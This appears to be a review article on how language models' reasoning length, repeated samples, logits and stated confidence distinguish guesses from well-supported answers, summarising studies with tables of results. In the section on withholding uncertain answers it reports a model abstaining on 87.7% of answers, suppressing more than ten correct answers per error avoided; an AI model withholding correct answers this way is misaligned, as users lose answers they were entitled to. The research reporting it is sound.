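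In the drift diffusion model, a higher drift makes decisions both more accurate and faster. At a bound of 1, raising the drift from 0.5 to 2 increases accuracy from 73% to 98% and reduces the mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.48. A higher bound makes decisions more accurate but slower, so by this comparison the more capable language models seem to have a higher bound. But Xu and colleagues don't assume a particular mechanism, and training that rewards long reasoning could produce the same correlation without a bound.

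Their model also can't show whether a particular answer is a guess, because it treats accuracy and length as independent once the question and the language model's ability and speed are fixed. A long trace is then evidence about the language model that wrote it, but not about whether this answer is right. The basic drift diffusion model has the same limitation, since it predicts the same response times for right and wrong answers to equally difficult questions.

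The competing-risks model of Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, removes this limitation. Medical statisticians use such models when patients can die from one of several causes. Here, the two competing events are finishing with a correct answer and finishing with a wrong one. Let h₁(t) be the rate at which responses still unfinished after t tokens finish correctly, and h₂(t) the rate at which they finish incorrectly. Then

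P(unfinished at t) = S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du)

P(correct by t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) h₁(u) du

If the rates of correct and wrong answers, h₁ and h₂, were constant at 0.8 and 0.2 per thousand tokens, 50.6% of responses would be correct after 1,000 tokens, 12.6% wrong and 36.8% unfinished. Four out of five finished answers would be correct, whatever their length. If h₁ falls while h₂ stays the same, later answers are less reliable.

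A race between two independent accumulators obeys the same equations. S(t) is the chance that neither has reached its threshold by time t, and h₁ and h₂ are the rates at which the first and second accumulators reach theirs. In race models of human decisions, these rates follow from the accumulators' speeds, thresholds and noise, whereas Jiang and colleagues fit flexible curves to the data. Two such rates can describe any pattern of finishing times for right and wrong answers, so a good fit does not show that a language model contains two accumulators.

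The data came from ten model configurations, each of which attempted 2,787 maths problems ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. In one problem, Qwen3-8B had to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One response reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens. Another made a division error, so it ruled out 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing primes at the limit. Chance made the responses differ, as in a diffusion process, but the second response was wrong because of a single error that it never corrected.

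In all ten configurations, the rate of correct completion rose early and then declined. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and in Gemma4-31B, the rate of incorrect completion eventually overtook it, so an answer that came this late on a problem with average features was more likely to be wrong than right. This could be because harder problems take longer, as with slow human decisions, and the features capture only part of a problem's difficulty. Letting the rates change with length reduced the prediction error on new problems by only 3.0%.

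When the weaker Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models failed, they usually gave a wrong answer. Most of the stronger configurations wrote longer responses and more often ran out of tokens. This resembles the difference between a low and a high bound, except that a person who runs out of time still has to choose, whereas a model that ran out of tokens gave no answer. Gemma4-31B was an exception. Its responses were short, and it had the highest share correct, about 97%, as one would expect from a high drift rate.

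### Trace length and human response time

The finding most often cited for this view comes from a 2025 study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted the models' tokens because processing time depends too much on the hardware. The models produced the most tokens on the problems that took people longest. An earlier version, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reported the same pattern for four kinds of reasoning, and the published study covered seven.

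Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, compare the trace length of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with human response time. Among problems of the same kind, the two had an average correlation of 0.57, which means that trace length accounts for about a third of the variance in human times. Across the seven kinds of problem, the correlation between the averages was 0.97, which is striking but rests on only seven points.

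Similar results have since come from other models. Hu and Wang found positive correlations, from 0.24 to 0.91, in all six tasks they gave to GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. In *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, Davidson (2025) found that three frontier models of the time produced longer traces for the cases that took people longer to decide. This is one of the few studies here to test frontier models, and its task requires judgement more than calculation.

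Hu and Wang also compared easy and hard versions of the same arithmetic, such as sums with and without carrying. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. This makes it unlikely that length reflects only general wordiness, but accumulation isn't needed to explain the result. Adding three numbers on paper takes more steps than adding two, even if every step is certain. In an accumulator, a hard question takes longer because the evidence is weak, so a test of this view would have to separate the effect of weak evidence from the effect of having more steps.

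Errors are a better test of whether reasoning tokens act like decision time, and on errors models and people differ. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared attempts at the same problem and found that models wrote more tokens when they got it wrong, while people spent less time on the trials they got wrong. The people may have given up while the models kept going. A later section covers how far reasoning length behaves like response time, including early commitment to an answer and an experiment on counting letters.

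### Repeated samples as votes

With repeated samples, the comparison with Wald's test becomes exact. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question and gives its favourite with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. An observer who knows these numbers, but not which answer is the favourite, can treat each sample as a vote. Each vote adds

log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85

to the log odds of the answer it supports. A confidence of 95% requires log odds of 2.94, and 2.94/0.85 is about 3.5, so the observer has to wait for a lead of four votes. The table shows how long this takes on average, and how long the same lead takes if the model is equally likely to give either answer.

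| Lead | Log odds | Confidence that the leader is the favourite | Average samples at 70% and 30% | Average samples at 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 84% | 3.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 93% | 6.4 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 97% | 9.3 | 16 |

Stopping early saves about half the samples. Sampling until one answer leads by four takes 9.3 samples on average, while a majority vote with a fixed number of samples would need 19 to identify the favourite as reliably. Dynamic voting saves samples in the same way.

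The last column describes a pure guess. One answer always wins eventually, as it does at zero drift, and the observer reports 97% confidence even though the model favours no answer. The test works better when guesses scatter over many answers. In the trivia experiment with Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, no answer appeared more than three times for most of the questions the model always got wrong, so a rule requiring a lead of four would have left those questions undecided.

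The table gives the confidence that an answer is the model's favourite, not that it is correct. Suppose the favourite is correct on 80% of questions with this 70–30 split, and the other answer is correct on the remaining 20%. Stopping at a lead of four then gives the correct answer 78% of the time, and unlimited sampling would raise this only to 80%. The remaining errors are false beliefs, where the model favours a wrong answer and more votes would only confirm that it does.

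Jiang and colleagues show how much samples can have in common. With a limit of 512 tokens, their model estimated the chance that a single response would be correct. If ten responses to the same question were independent and each had that chance, at least one would be correct in 90% of cases. The observed figure was about 51%. Errors in the estimates explain part of the gap. Responses to one question also share its difficulty and the model's knowledge, so they tend to succeed or fail together. When the researchers corrected the estimates and allowed for differences between questions, the prediction fell to 52%.

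In 2012, the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed a similar account of human confidence, called the self-consistency model. When people choose between two answers, they draw a small sample of considerations, such as facts, associations and hunches, each of which favours one answer. They choose the answer with more support, and their confidence depends on how much the considerations agree. They can stop sooner when the first few agree, which would explain why people tend to be more confident in answers they reach faster.

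Koriat assumed that people draw on much the same pool of considerations because they have learned from the same environment. Confidence should then depend on how popular an answer is, not on whether it is true. He found that on questions most people get wrong, those who choose the popular wrong answer tend to be more confident than the few who choose the right one. Repeated sampling has the same weakness if the model's training texts favour a misconception. The main difference is that a person samples considerations before giving one answer, whereas the program samples complete answers, and the language model generates each one without access to the earlier ones.

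Votes are easy to count in multiple-choice questions, but in free text "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" look like different answers. Semantic entropy, popularized by the 2024 article on confabulation discussed in the opening section, therefore groups answers that imply each other. It then computes the same entropy as the early-exit rules, but over these groups.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Seven answers mean Canberra, in three wordings that appear three, two and two times, and the other three all read "Sydney". The entropy is 1.37 over wordings but 0.61 over meanings. If the ten answers named ten different cities, both entropies would be 2.30. The method draws a fixed number of samples and then measures their spread, so it corresponds to a fixed-time decision and uses as many samples when the model knows the answer as when it guesses.

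## The view that the final logits already measure the evidence

Repeated sampling is a slow way to find out which answer a model is most likely to give, because the model already computes logits for the possible next tokens each time it writes one. When the answer is a single letter or word, these logits might be enough to show how well supported it is, without following it across layers, reasoning tokens or samples. On this view, the final logit difference behaves like the decision variable of a human or animal observer, regardless of what happens inside the model, so it should tend to be small for guesses and large for well-founded answers.

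Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues make the case for this view in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They use a framework from neuroscience called statistical decision confidence, which defines confidence as the probability that a choice is correct given the decision variable. In the simplest version, this variable is the noisy impression d from the earlier example, whose sign fixes the choice and whose size fixes the probability that the choice is correct. Nobody can observe d inside a language model, so the researchers test whether the logit difference, LD, could be a readout of it:

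LD = f(d)

Here f can be any function that always increases. LD has to put answers in the same order as d or the probability of being correct would, but it doesn't have to equal either.

### Varied images in place of noise

Testing this requires the decision variable to vary while the difficulty stays the same. In people, noise in the brain makes it vary, but a language model has no such noise, so showing it the same image a thousand times yields only one data point.

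Kumaran and colleagues therefore used many different images with equally strong evidence. In their contrast task, the model received two patches of random visual noise side by side and had to pick the one with the higher contrast. The difference in contrast set the strength of the evidence, and the researchers drew new noise for both patches on every trial. Two images that each have a contrast difference of 0.1 are equally hard by design, but the details of the noise might push LD towards the right answer in one and towards the wrong answer in the other. Experiments with moving dots are similar, because the dots differ between trials of equal strength. In two further tasks, the model had to pick the larger of two circles and classify a shape as angular or round. Here the researchers varied the exact position of the shapes and, in the last task, also their size.

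As with the paths across layers, the variation is between inputs, not within a single answer, so a model that misjudges an image will misjudge it the same way again.

### The four tests

The main results come from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that accepts images. Its choices in the contrast task followed the evidence. As the contrast of the right patch rose relative to the left, the share of "right" answers increased along a smooth S-shaped curve. When the patches had an average contrast of 0.28, increasing the contrast difference by 0.088 raised that share from 25% to 75%. The model was slightly biased toward answering "left", and gave both answers equally often when the right patch's contrast was higher by 0.019.

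LD also followed the evidence. Its average changed almost linearly with the contrast difference and changed sign near the point where the model's choices switched. However, any score that increases with contrast, even a crude rule of thumb, would pass these two tests.

The third test is whether LD predicts correctness among equally difficult trials. When trials were sorted into four bands of stimulus strength, a one-unit increase in |LD|, the size of the logit difference, within a band multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 62. The bands were coarse, so some trials in each were still easier than others. But adding |LD| to stimulus strength also improved prediction. Stimulus strength alone separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.864, |LD| alone with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926.

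The strictest test is the folded-X pattern, in which confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials and falls on errors. For every unit of contrast difference, |LD| rose by 8.08 on correct trials and fell by 1.11 on errors. This asymmetry is not unusual, since human confidence ratings also fell much less on errors than they rose on correct trials. In the circle task the slopes were +7.21 on correct trials and −3.70 on errors, even though the model was so biased against answering "below" that it would have chosen it for only about 12.5% of pairs of equal circles.

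|LD| varies between answers, as the decision variable does in a fixed-time decision. If the model stopped at a bound, |LD| would be the same for every answer and could not pass the last two tests. Kumaran and colleagues make no claim about how the model arrives at LD, so their results are compatible with gradual accumulation, sudden commitment or neither.

### Replications in other models

Three other models gave similar results. In Gemma 3 12B, |LD| predicted correctness among trials of similar difficulty in all three tasks, and the folded X appeared for circles and shapes. The one exception was the contrast task, where |LD| rose steeply on correct trials but stayed flat on errors. The researchers treat this as neutral, because confidence on errors neither fell as predicted nor rose as it might if LD did not follow the decision variable.

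Gemma 4 12B showed the folded X for contrast and shapes. The researchers left out its results on the circle task because it answered only 50.9% of trials correctly and mostly repeated one answer.

The fourth model, Gemini Flash 3, reasons before it answers, which makes "final logits" ambiguous. Once the reasoning trace states an answer, the logits become almost certain of it and no longer reflect how strong the evidence was. The researchers therefore cut each trace at 90% of its length and asked for an answer there. Accuracy at that point did not differ detectably from accuracy after the full trace. LD then passed the tests in the contrast task, with standardised slopes of +13.84 on correct trials and −19.10 on errors. So a reasoning model's logits are informative only if researchers read them at the right moment. Unlike the other models, Gemini Flash 3 is not a small or mid-sized open-weight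 model, and the researchers did not give it the circle, shape or memory tasks.

### What the tests can tell apart

Researchers usually judge a confidence score by its calibration. Dividing |LD| by a constant and converting the result to a probability gives a score that does well on this measure. But a score can be well calibrated without measuring the evidence behind a particular answer.

Suppose half of all trials have a stimulus of 0.5 and half have a stimulus of 2, with noise of standard deviation 1. An observer gets 69% of the weak trials right and 98% of the strong ones. A score that is 69% on every weak trial and 98% on every strong one is perfectly calibrated. It has an AUROC of 0.76, because most errors occur on weak trials. But it is the same for correct answers and errors of equal difficulty, and it is higher for errors on strong trials than for errors on weak ones, so it would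 fail the third and fourth tests. LD passes both, so it must contain more specific information than how hard the question is.

The tests are less able to rule out a score that mixes in irrelevant information. If a detail of the noise patches swayed the model despite being unrelated to contrast, and varied randomly from image to image, it would act exactly like the noise in d. The design depends on irrelevant details having this effect. The tests can detect an irrelevant influence only if it disturbs the relation between LD and the strength of the evidence.

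Kumaran and colleagues say their data also can't show whether LD represents the probability of being correct or the raw strength of the evidence, a question that remains open for human confidence too. They changed only the strength of the stimulus, and when the noise always has the same spread, both quantities put trials in the same order and produce a folded X. As in the human experiments, only a change in the reliability of the evidence could separate them. If the noise increased, the same LD would go with lower accuracy if it measured raw evidence, but with the same accuracy if it measured probability.

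William Adler and Wei Ji Ma object that the folded X depends on the choice of stimuli. Their objection is weaker here because the correct answer follows directly from the stimulus. Still, many different confidence scores produce the folded X, so finding it in LD is good evidence that LD orders answers by their support, but weak evidence for any particular computation.

### Comparing cities from memory

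Noise patches differ greatly from factual questions. In the study's closest test, Qwen judged which city had the larger population in each of 50,000 pairs. The study used the ratio of the true populations as stimulus strength, but this is only a rough measure of the model's evidence, which depends on what it learned about each city.

Qwen was right 61.8% of the time. It preferred whichever city came first, and chose the two equally often when the first had only 58% of the second's population. Still, average LD increased with the population ratio, and |LD| predicted correctness among pairs with similar ratios. The folded X also appeared, with slopes of +0.304 on correct answers and −0.145 on errors. Gemma 3 12B was right 60.5% of the time and showed the folded X more clearly, with slopes of +0.678 and −0.589.

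On average, |LD| fell when Qwen made errors on easy pairs. It should have stayed high if Qwen had mostly missed those pairs because it had learned that the smaller city was larger, so near-ties in the model's evidence are a better explanation for most of the errors. Some could still be firm false beliefs, since the average can fall even if a minority of the errors are confident.

LD passed the tests, but it isn't a good error detector. Its AUROC was 0.59 in both models. An unbiased observer who gets 61.8% right at a single difficulty, and whose confidence perfectly reflects the impression behind each answer, would reach only 0.60. The comparison is rough, because the city pairs varied in difficulty and Qwen was biased, but it suggests that the low AUROC comes largely from weak evidence rather than a poor readout.

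The question format also makes the task easier to measure than ordinary recall, because the researchers supplied two candidates and could rank pairs by difficulty. A model asked for the capital of Australia has to come up with the candidates itself, and researchers have no obvious scale of stimulus strength on which to test its answer.

### Withholding uncertain answers

If LD measures evidence, a model could use it to decide when to abstain. The researchers showed Qwen its own earlier answers to the contrast task and let it either give each answer to the user or abstain. They instructed it to abstain unless it thought the answer had a 60% chance of being correct, and told it that abstaining would disappoint the user.

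Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers. Its accuracy was 92.2% before withholding and 99.95% on the answers it gave. LD predicted which answers Qwen would withhold with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for image difficulty, and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.843. On 91.6% of trials, Qwen's decision matched a rule that withholds the answers with the lowest |LD|. Two unrelated policies that each withheld 87.7% of answers would agree on about 78% of trials.

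Of 1,000 answers, about 922 were correct at first. Qwen gave 123, nearly all of them correct, and withheld 877, of which about 800 were correct and 77 wrong. This caution suppressed more than ten correct answers for every error it avoided. The withheld answers were correct 91.2% of the time, far above the 60% threshold in the instruction, so a model that treated the threshold as a probability should have given most of them.

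Kumaran and colleagues describe the policy as near-optimal, but this is true only of which answers Qwen kept, not how many. They chose the 60% figure by trial and error, because stricter wordings made the model abstain almost always and looser ones almost never. The figure seems to have adjusted how cautious the model was, rather than serving as a probability that the model compared with its confidence.

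### Where the folded X disappears

The pattern does not hold in more complex visual reasoning. The researchers tested Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 on questions about CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with coloured objects. The models had to say either whether two groups contained the same number of objects or whether an object with certain features was present. The researchers made the questions harder by blurring the images.

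|LD| still helped to predict correctness. Adding it to the amount of blur raised the AUROC by between 0.029 and 0.072, and in most analyses it remained useful after the researchers allowed for other features of the scene, such as crowding. But confidence in errors no longer clearly fell as images became sharper:

| Model | Question | Slope of \|LD\| when correct | Slope of \|LD\| when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
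| Qwen2.5-7B | Equal numbers | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Object present | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Equal numbers | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Object present | +0.62 | +0.14 |

The researchers regard the error slopes as roughly flat except in the first row, where the slope is slightly positive.

In their reading, this doesn't refute the account, because blur only removes information and doesn't favour one answer over another. Nobody knows how a given amount of blur affects the model's decision variable, and without a model of that process, the theory doesn't predict a folded X. The human research supports this defence, because even ideal confidence can rise on errors when the observer can see how clear the stimulus is, and blur is easy to see.

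On the rival reading, the account fails here. LD may track a decision variable when a model compares two patches, but become a looser mixture of preferences when the model has to find, filter and count objects. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that the model could be using irrelevant information, ignoring relevant information or combining evidence badly. They illustrate the first possibility with a model that has to choose which of two items appeared more often during an experiment. If the model can't separate how often the items appeared from how familiar they already were from training, its logits will reflect both.

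The CLEVR results are not enough to determine which of these readings is correct. But if every failure can be blamed on a poor model of the task, the account can be tested only on tasks simple enough to model well. For reasoning and open questions, the evidence so far shows that LD predicts correctness, which researchers already knew, but not that LD is a decision variable. Better evidence would come from testing a prediction about a complex task, made before anyone looks at the logits.

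### How much of the evidence reaches the confidence score

Several studies from 2026 measure how much of the information behind a choice is still present in a model's confidence. They use meta-d′ and the M-ratio, which come from research on human metacognition. An M-ratio of 1 means that none of this information is lost. Most of these studies use confidence that the model states as a number, which may differ from what its logits imply.

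*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested three models on tasks with two possible answers, where meta-d′ has a clear meaning. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

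| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
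| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so stated confidence always lost some of the information behind the choice. GPT-5's M-ratio was about the same in all three tasks, although its AUROC varied from 0.73 to 0.87, mostly because the tasks differed in difficulty. A higher AUROC can also come with a lower M-ratio, as it does for DeepSeek judging sentiment compared with Mistral judging speech and writing.

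A model can have a respectable M-ratio without producing a useful score. In the last row, an ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 0.86 and a fine-grained scale would have an AUROC of about 0.64. Mistral reached only 0.55, probably because outside the sentiment task it used little more than two of the five ratings.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied the strength of written evidence. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, read invented case descriptions and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Its stated confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger and lower when information was missing. In 108 trials with a correct answer, it was right 93.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.876. It made only seven errors, too few to estimate meta-d′ reliably, and Nazzal treats that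 estimate as exploratory. Five of the seven came from cases that moderately favoured Alzheimer's but included conflicting signs. In those cases the model was right 44% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 73%.

Meta-d′ is hard to apply to open-ended questions, because d′ measures how well someone separates two kinds of stimulus, and trivia questions don't come in two kinds. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a different measure for this reason. Some researchers instead treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two stimuli. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, objects that d′ and meta-d′ are then calculated from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio no longer measures efficiency.

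This objection applies to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which calculates d′ from the confidence given to correct and wrong answers. The paper tests six models on exam questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and reports M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. Its comparison of rating scales is more informative than these absolute values. Asking for confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 raised every model's ratio by 0.03 to 0.07, while a scale from 60 to 100 lowered GPT-5.2's ratio to 0.69. On the usual scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on a tendency to give round numbers.

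M-ratios for open questions can also change for technical reasons. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its internal numbers stored at two levels of precision. For arts and literature, the M-ratio was 0.61 at the lower precision and 1.54 at the higher one, which moved the subject from last to first among four. The subjects' AUROC ranking did not change. Several d′ values were below 0.5, and dividing by values that small makes the M-ratio unstable.

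For *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that needs no pair of stimuli:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, and I is the part of that uncertainty that confidence removes. Confidence was the average log probability of the answer's tokens, computed from the logits rather than stated by the model. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered trivia questions in their own words. The measure ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for the base version of Llama-3, and the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.85. An earlier version of the study reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli withdrew this claim after finding that the automatic marking had counted many of the wordiest model's correct answers as wrong.

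When the base version of Llama-3 answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 48% to 74%. Token probabilities therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better here than LD did for pairs of cities. One likely reason is that a guess between two cities is right half the time, whereas a guess at an open trivia question is nearly always wrong. A low score that identifies a trivia answer as a guess can therefore also identify it as an error, without having to distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones.

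## The view that models evaluate an answer after giving it

A model computes the logits for an answer before that answer is part of the text. Once it has written "Sydney", it can process the question and answer together, which may reveal that they don't fit. On this view, this second evaluation provides the best sign of a guess. It is partly separate from the process that chose the answer, as in Fleming and Daw's theory of second-order confidence. Nearly all the evidence comes from Dharshan Kumaran's group at Google DeepMind, which also ran the logit tests in the previous section.

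### Recall and recognition

People can catch an error because their brains are still processing evidence when they respond. A language model has no such evidence left to process. After it answers, the question and the model's weights are the same as before, and the only new input is the answer itself.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, argue that having the answer as input changes the task, much as recognition differs from recall. Recall requires finding an answer to a question, while recognition only requires judging whether a given answer fits. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still know that "Sydney" is wrong on hearing it.

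Evaluating an answer after giving it could help catch confabulation in particular. A model that has learned nothing about the capital can't recognise the right answer, but it may find the pairing of question and answer unfamiliar, which would suggest a guess. A false belief would be harder to catch because the pairing would seem familiar. Answering and checking also use the same weights, so the check may repeat the original mistake, like two human signals that share much of their noise.

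### Confidence stored after the answer

A model that reports 80% confidence might work out this number only when asked, or evaluate every answer automatically and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers.

The model first answered trivia questions. It then received each question again with its own answer, followed by a newline token and a request to choose one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model's state at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so its state at the newline can't depend on the request. If that state already determines the rating, the model must have evaluated the answer before the request.

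The first test used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal state and observing how its output changes. To get the vector, the researchers averaged the states for 25 answers with the highest confidence and, separately, for 25 with the lowest, then took the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were correct. Adding this vector at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the colon where the model was about to write its rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token right after the newline or at the one right before the answer.

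In the second test, called patching, the researchers replaced the initial vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other trials, so the model no longer had information about which answer it was rating. It then gave the lowest rating to answers it had previously rated highly. Next, the researchers restored the original state at a single position in a single layer. At layer 25, restoring the state at the newline recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none.

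The restored state might describe the answer itself rather than its quality, so the researchers also swapped newline states between questions. A state from a low-rated answer reduced the rating of a confident answer, and the reverse swap increased the low-rated answer's rating. Both effects were larger than the effects of swaps between answers with similar ratings.

Finally, the researchers stopped the last token from attending directly to the question and answer in a short prompt for a digit from 0 to 9. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control. Stopping the last token from attending to the newline changed about 21%. In the longer prompt with ten levels, blocking the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

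These tests show that the newline state influences the rating, but the partial recovery in the patching test suggests that it isn't the only influence. The state also contains information about the model's stated confidence beyond how probable the answer was. Six measures based on the log probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the newline state explained a further 38%.

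Models may sometimes evaluate an answer before giving it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and examined its state just before it chose. That state predicted 39% of the variance in the confidence it later reported. In multiple choice, the model sees every candidate before it answers, so it can compare them with the question first. The case for a separate evaluation after the answer is therefore strongest for open-ended questions.

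The patching and swap results also held in Qwen2.5-7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, however, erasing the information at the newline did not affect the ratings, evidently because the model could use similar information at the end of its reasoning trace.

### Checking and correcting an answer

If a model evaluates its answers automatically, the evaluation might also help it detect errors. In the error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions in three steps. First, the model gave a short answer and its confidence, without written reasoning. It then received the question and its answer again and answered "Y" or "N" to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it received this verdict and gave a second answer. The researchers used greedy decoding throughout, so a better second answer could not come from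 random sampling.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 245 would be wrong, and the model would flag 78 of these along with 15 correct answers. About five in six flagged answers would therefore be wrong.

Much of this failure comes from a bias towards "Y". The study measured the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones as a d′ of 1.67. If noise is normally distributed, as is usually assumed, an unbiased judge with the same d′ would catch about 80% of the errors but also flag 20% of the correct answers.

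The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. Only about a third of these changes produced a correct answer. In the example of 1,000 answers, it would change about 120 wrong answers and correct roughly 40 of them, which is enough to explain the gain in accuracy.

Gemma detected mistakes more easily when they were not its own. The researchers had another model invent wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and presented them as a candidate's. Gemma endorsed 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. It endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers when they were also presented as a candidate's. One reason is that Gemma knew the correct answer to most of these questions, whereas its own errors came from questions where its knowledge had failed.

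### Predicting the verdict and predicting the truth

The researchers then compared three predictors of whether the model will flag an answer: the average log probability of the answer's tokens, the stated confidence, and a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal state, here at the newline). The table gives the AUROC of each, with a separate probe for each outcome.

| Score | Whether the answer is correct (all answers) | Whether the model flags it (wrong answers) | Whether a changed answer is correct (wrong answers) |
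|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Probe at the newline | – | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The middle column is the main evidence for a second evaluation. Among wrong answers, log probability does not predict which ones the model will flag, while stated confidence predicts this fairly well. The probe's predictions are nearly perfect, even though it uses a state from before the model reads the request to check its answer. An additional analysis gives 0.53 for log probability and 0.70 for stated confidence, which supports the same conclusion.

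Kumaran and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a model relying only on the probability of its answer could never classify that answer as wrong, because greedy decoding always chooses the most probable answer. Strictly, this holds only for questions with two options. In an open question, the most probable answer might have a probability of 30%, and a model could use that figure alone to classify the answer as probably wrong. The AUROC of 0.48 is better evidence, because it shows that the model's judgments of its errors don't follow log probability.

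However, the middle column measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is correct. Every answer in that column is wrong, so a perfect error detector would flag them all. The probe instead separates the errors that the model will reject from those it will endorse. Even if the probe had an AUROC of 1 and predicted every verdict, the model would still endorse 68% of its errors.

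The first column shows that stated confidence predicts whether an answer is correct no better than log probability does. The verdict, treated as a score with two values, "Y" and "N", does worse, with an AUROC of about 0.65. In this experiment, the second evaluation has no clear advantage over the logits for identifying which answers to distrust.

The last column shows how well each measure predicts whether the model knows enough to correct an error once it has decided to change its answer. Log probability and stated confidence are barely better than chance. The probe does slightly better, at 0.61 on 856 changed answers, compared with 0.68 for Qwen2.5-7B. So the newline state contains some information about whether a correction will succeed, but too little to rely on for a single answer.

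The researchers also checked whether the probe had just learned which questions are difficult. They estimated the model's knowledge of each question from 20 sampled answers. The newline state still improved predictions of which answers the model would change and whether the second answer would be correct.

Patching confirmed that the newline can affect the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the answer's tokens, d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 in 1,000 trials, and restoring the newline at layer 30 recovered about 74% of the loss. But erasing only the newline's information had no effect, because the last token of the answer contained much of the same information.

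In terms of the human theories, this looks more like a separate signal than continued accumulation. If the model kept adding to the evidence that selected the answer, the newline state should still reflect that evidence. But among wrong answers, the probe's score had a correlation of only 0.02 with log probability.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

If a signal predicts the model's own verdict on its answer much better than log probability does, but is no better at predicting whether the answer is correct, it may not be an estimate of correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects how committed the model is to its answer.

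Eight models answered a question and rated their confidence. In a later step, they saw their answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". Four of the models wrote out reasoning first, including Kimi K2 Think and Gemini Flash 3, so the behavioural results cover larger models than the tests of internal states do. For each confidence score, Kumaran calculated

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

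The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The gap for log probabilities was close to zero, so they predicted the decision about as well as they predicted the truth.

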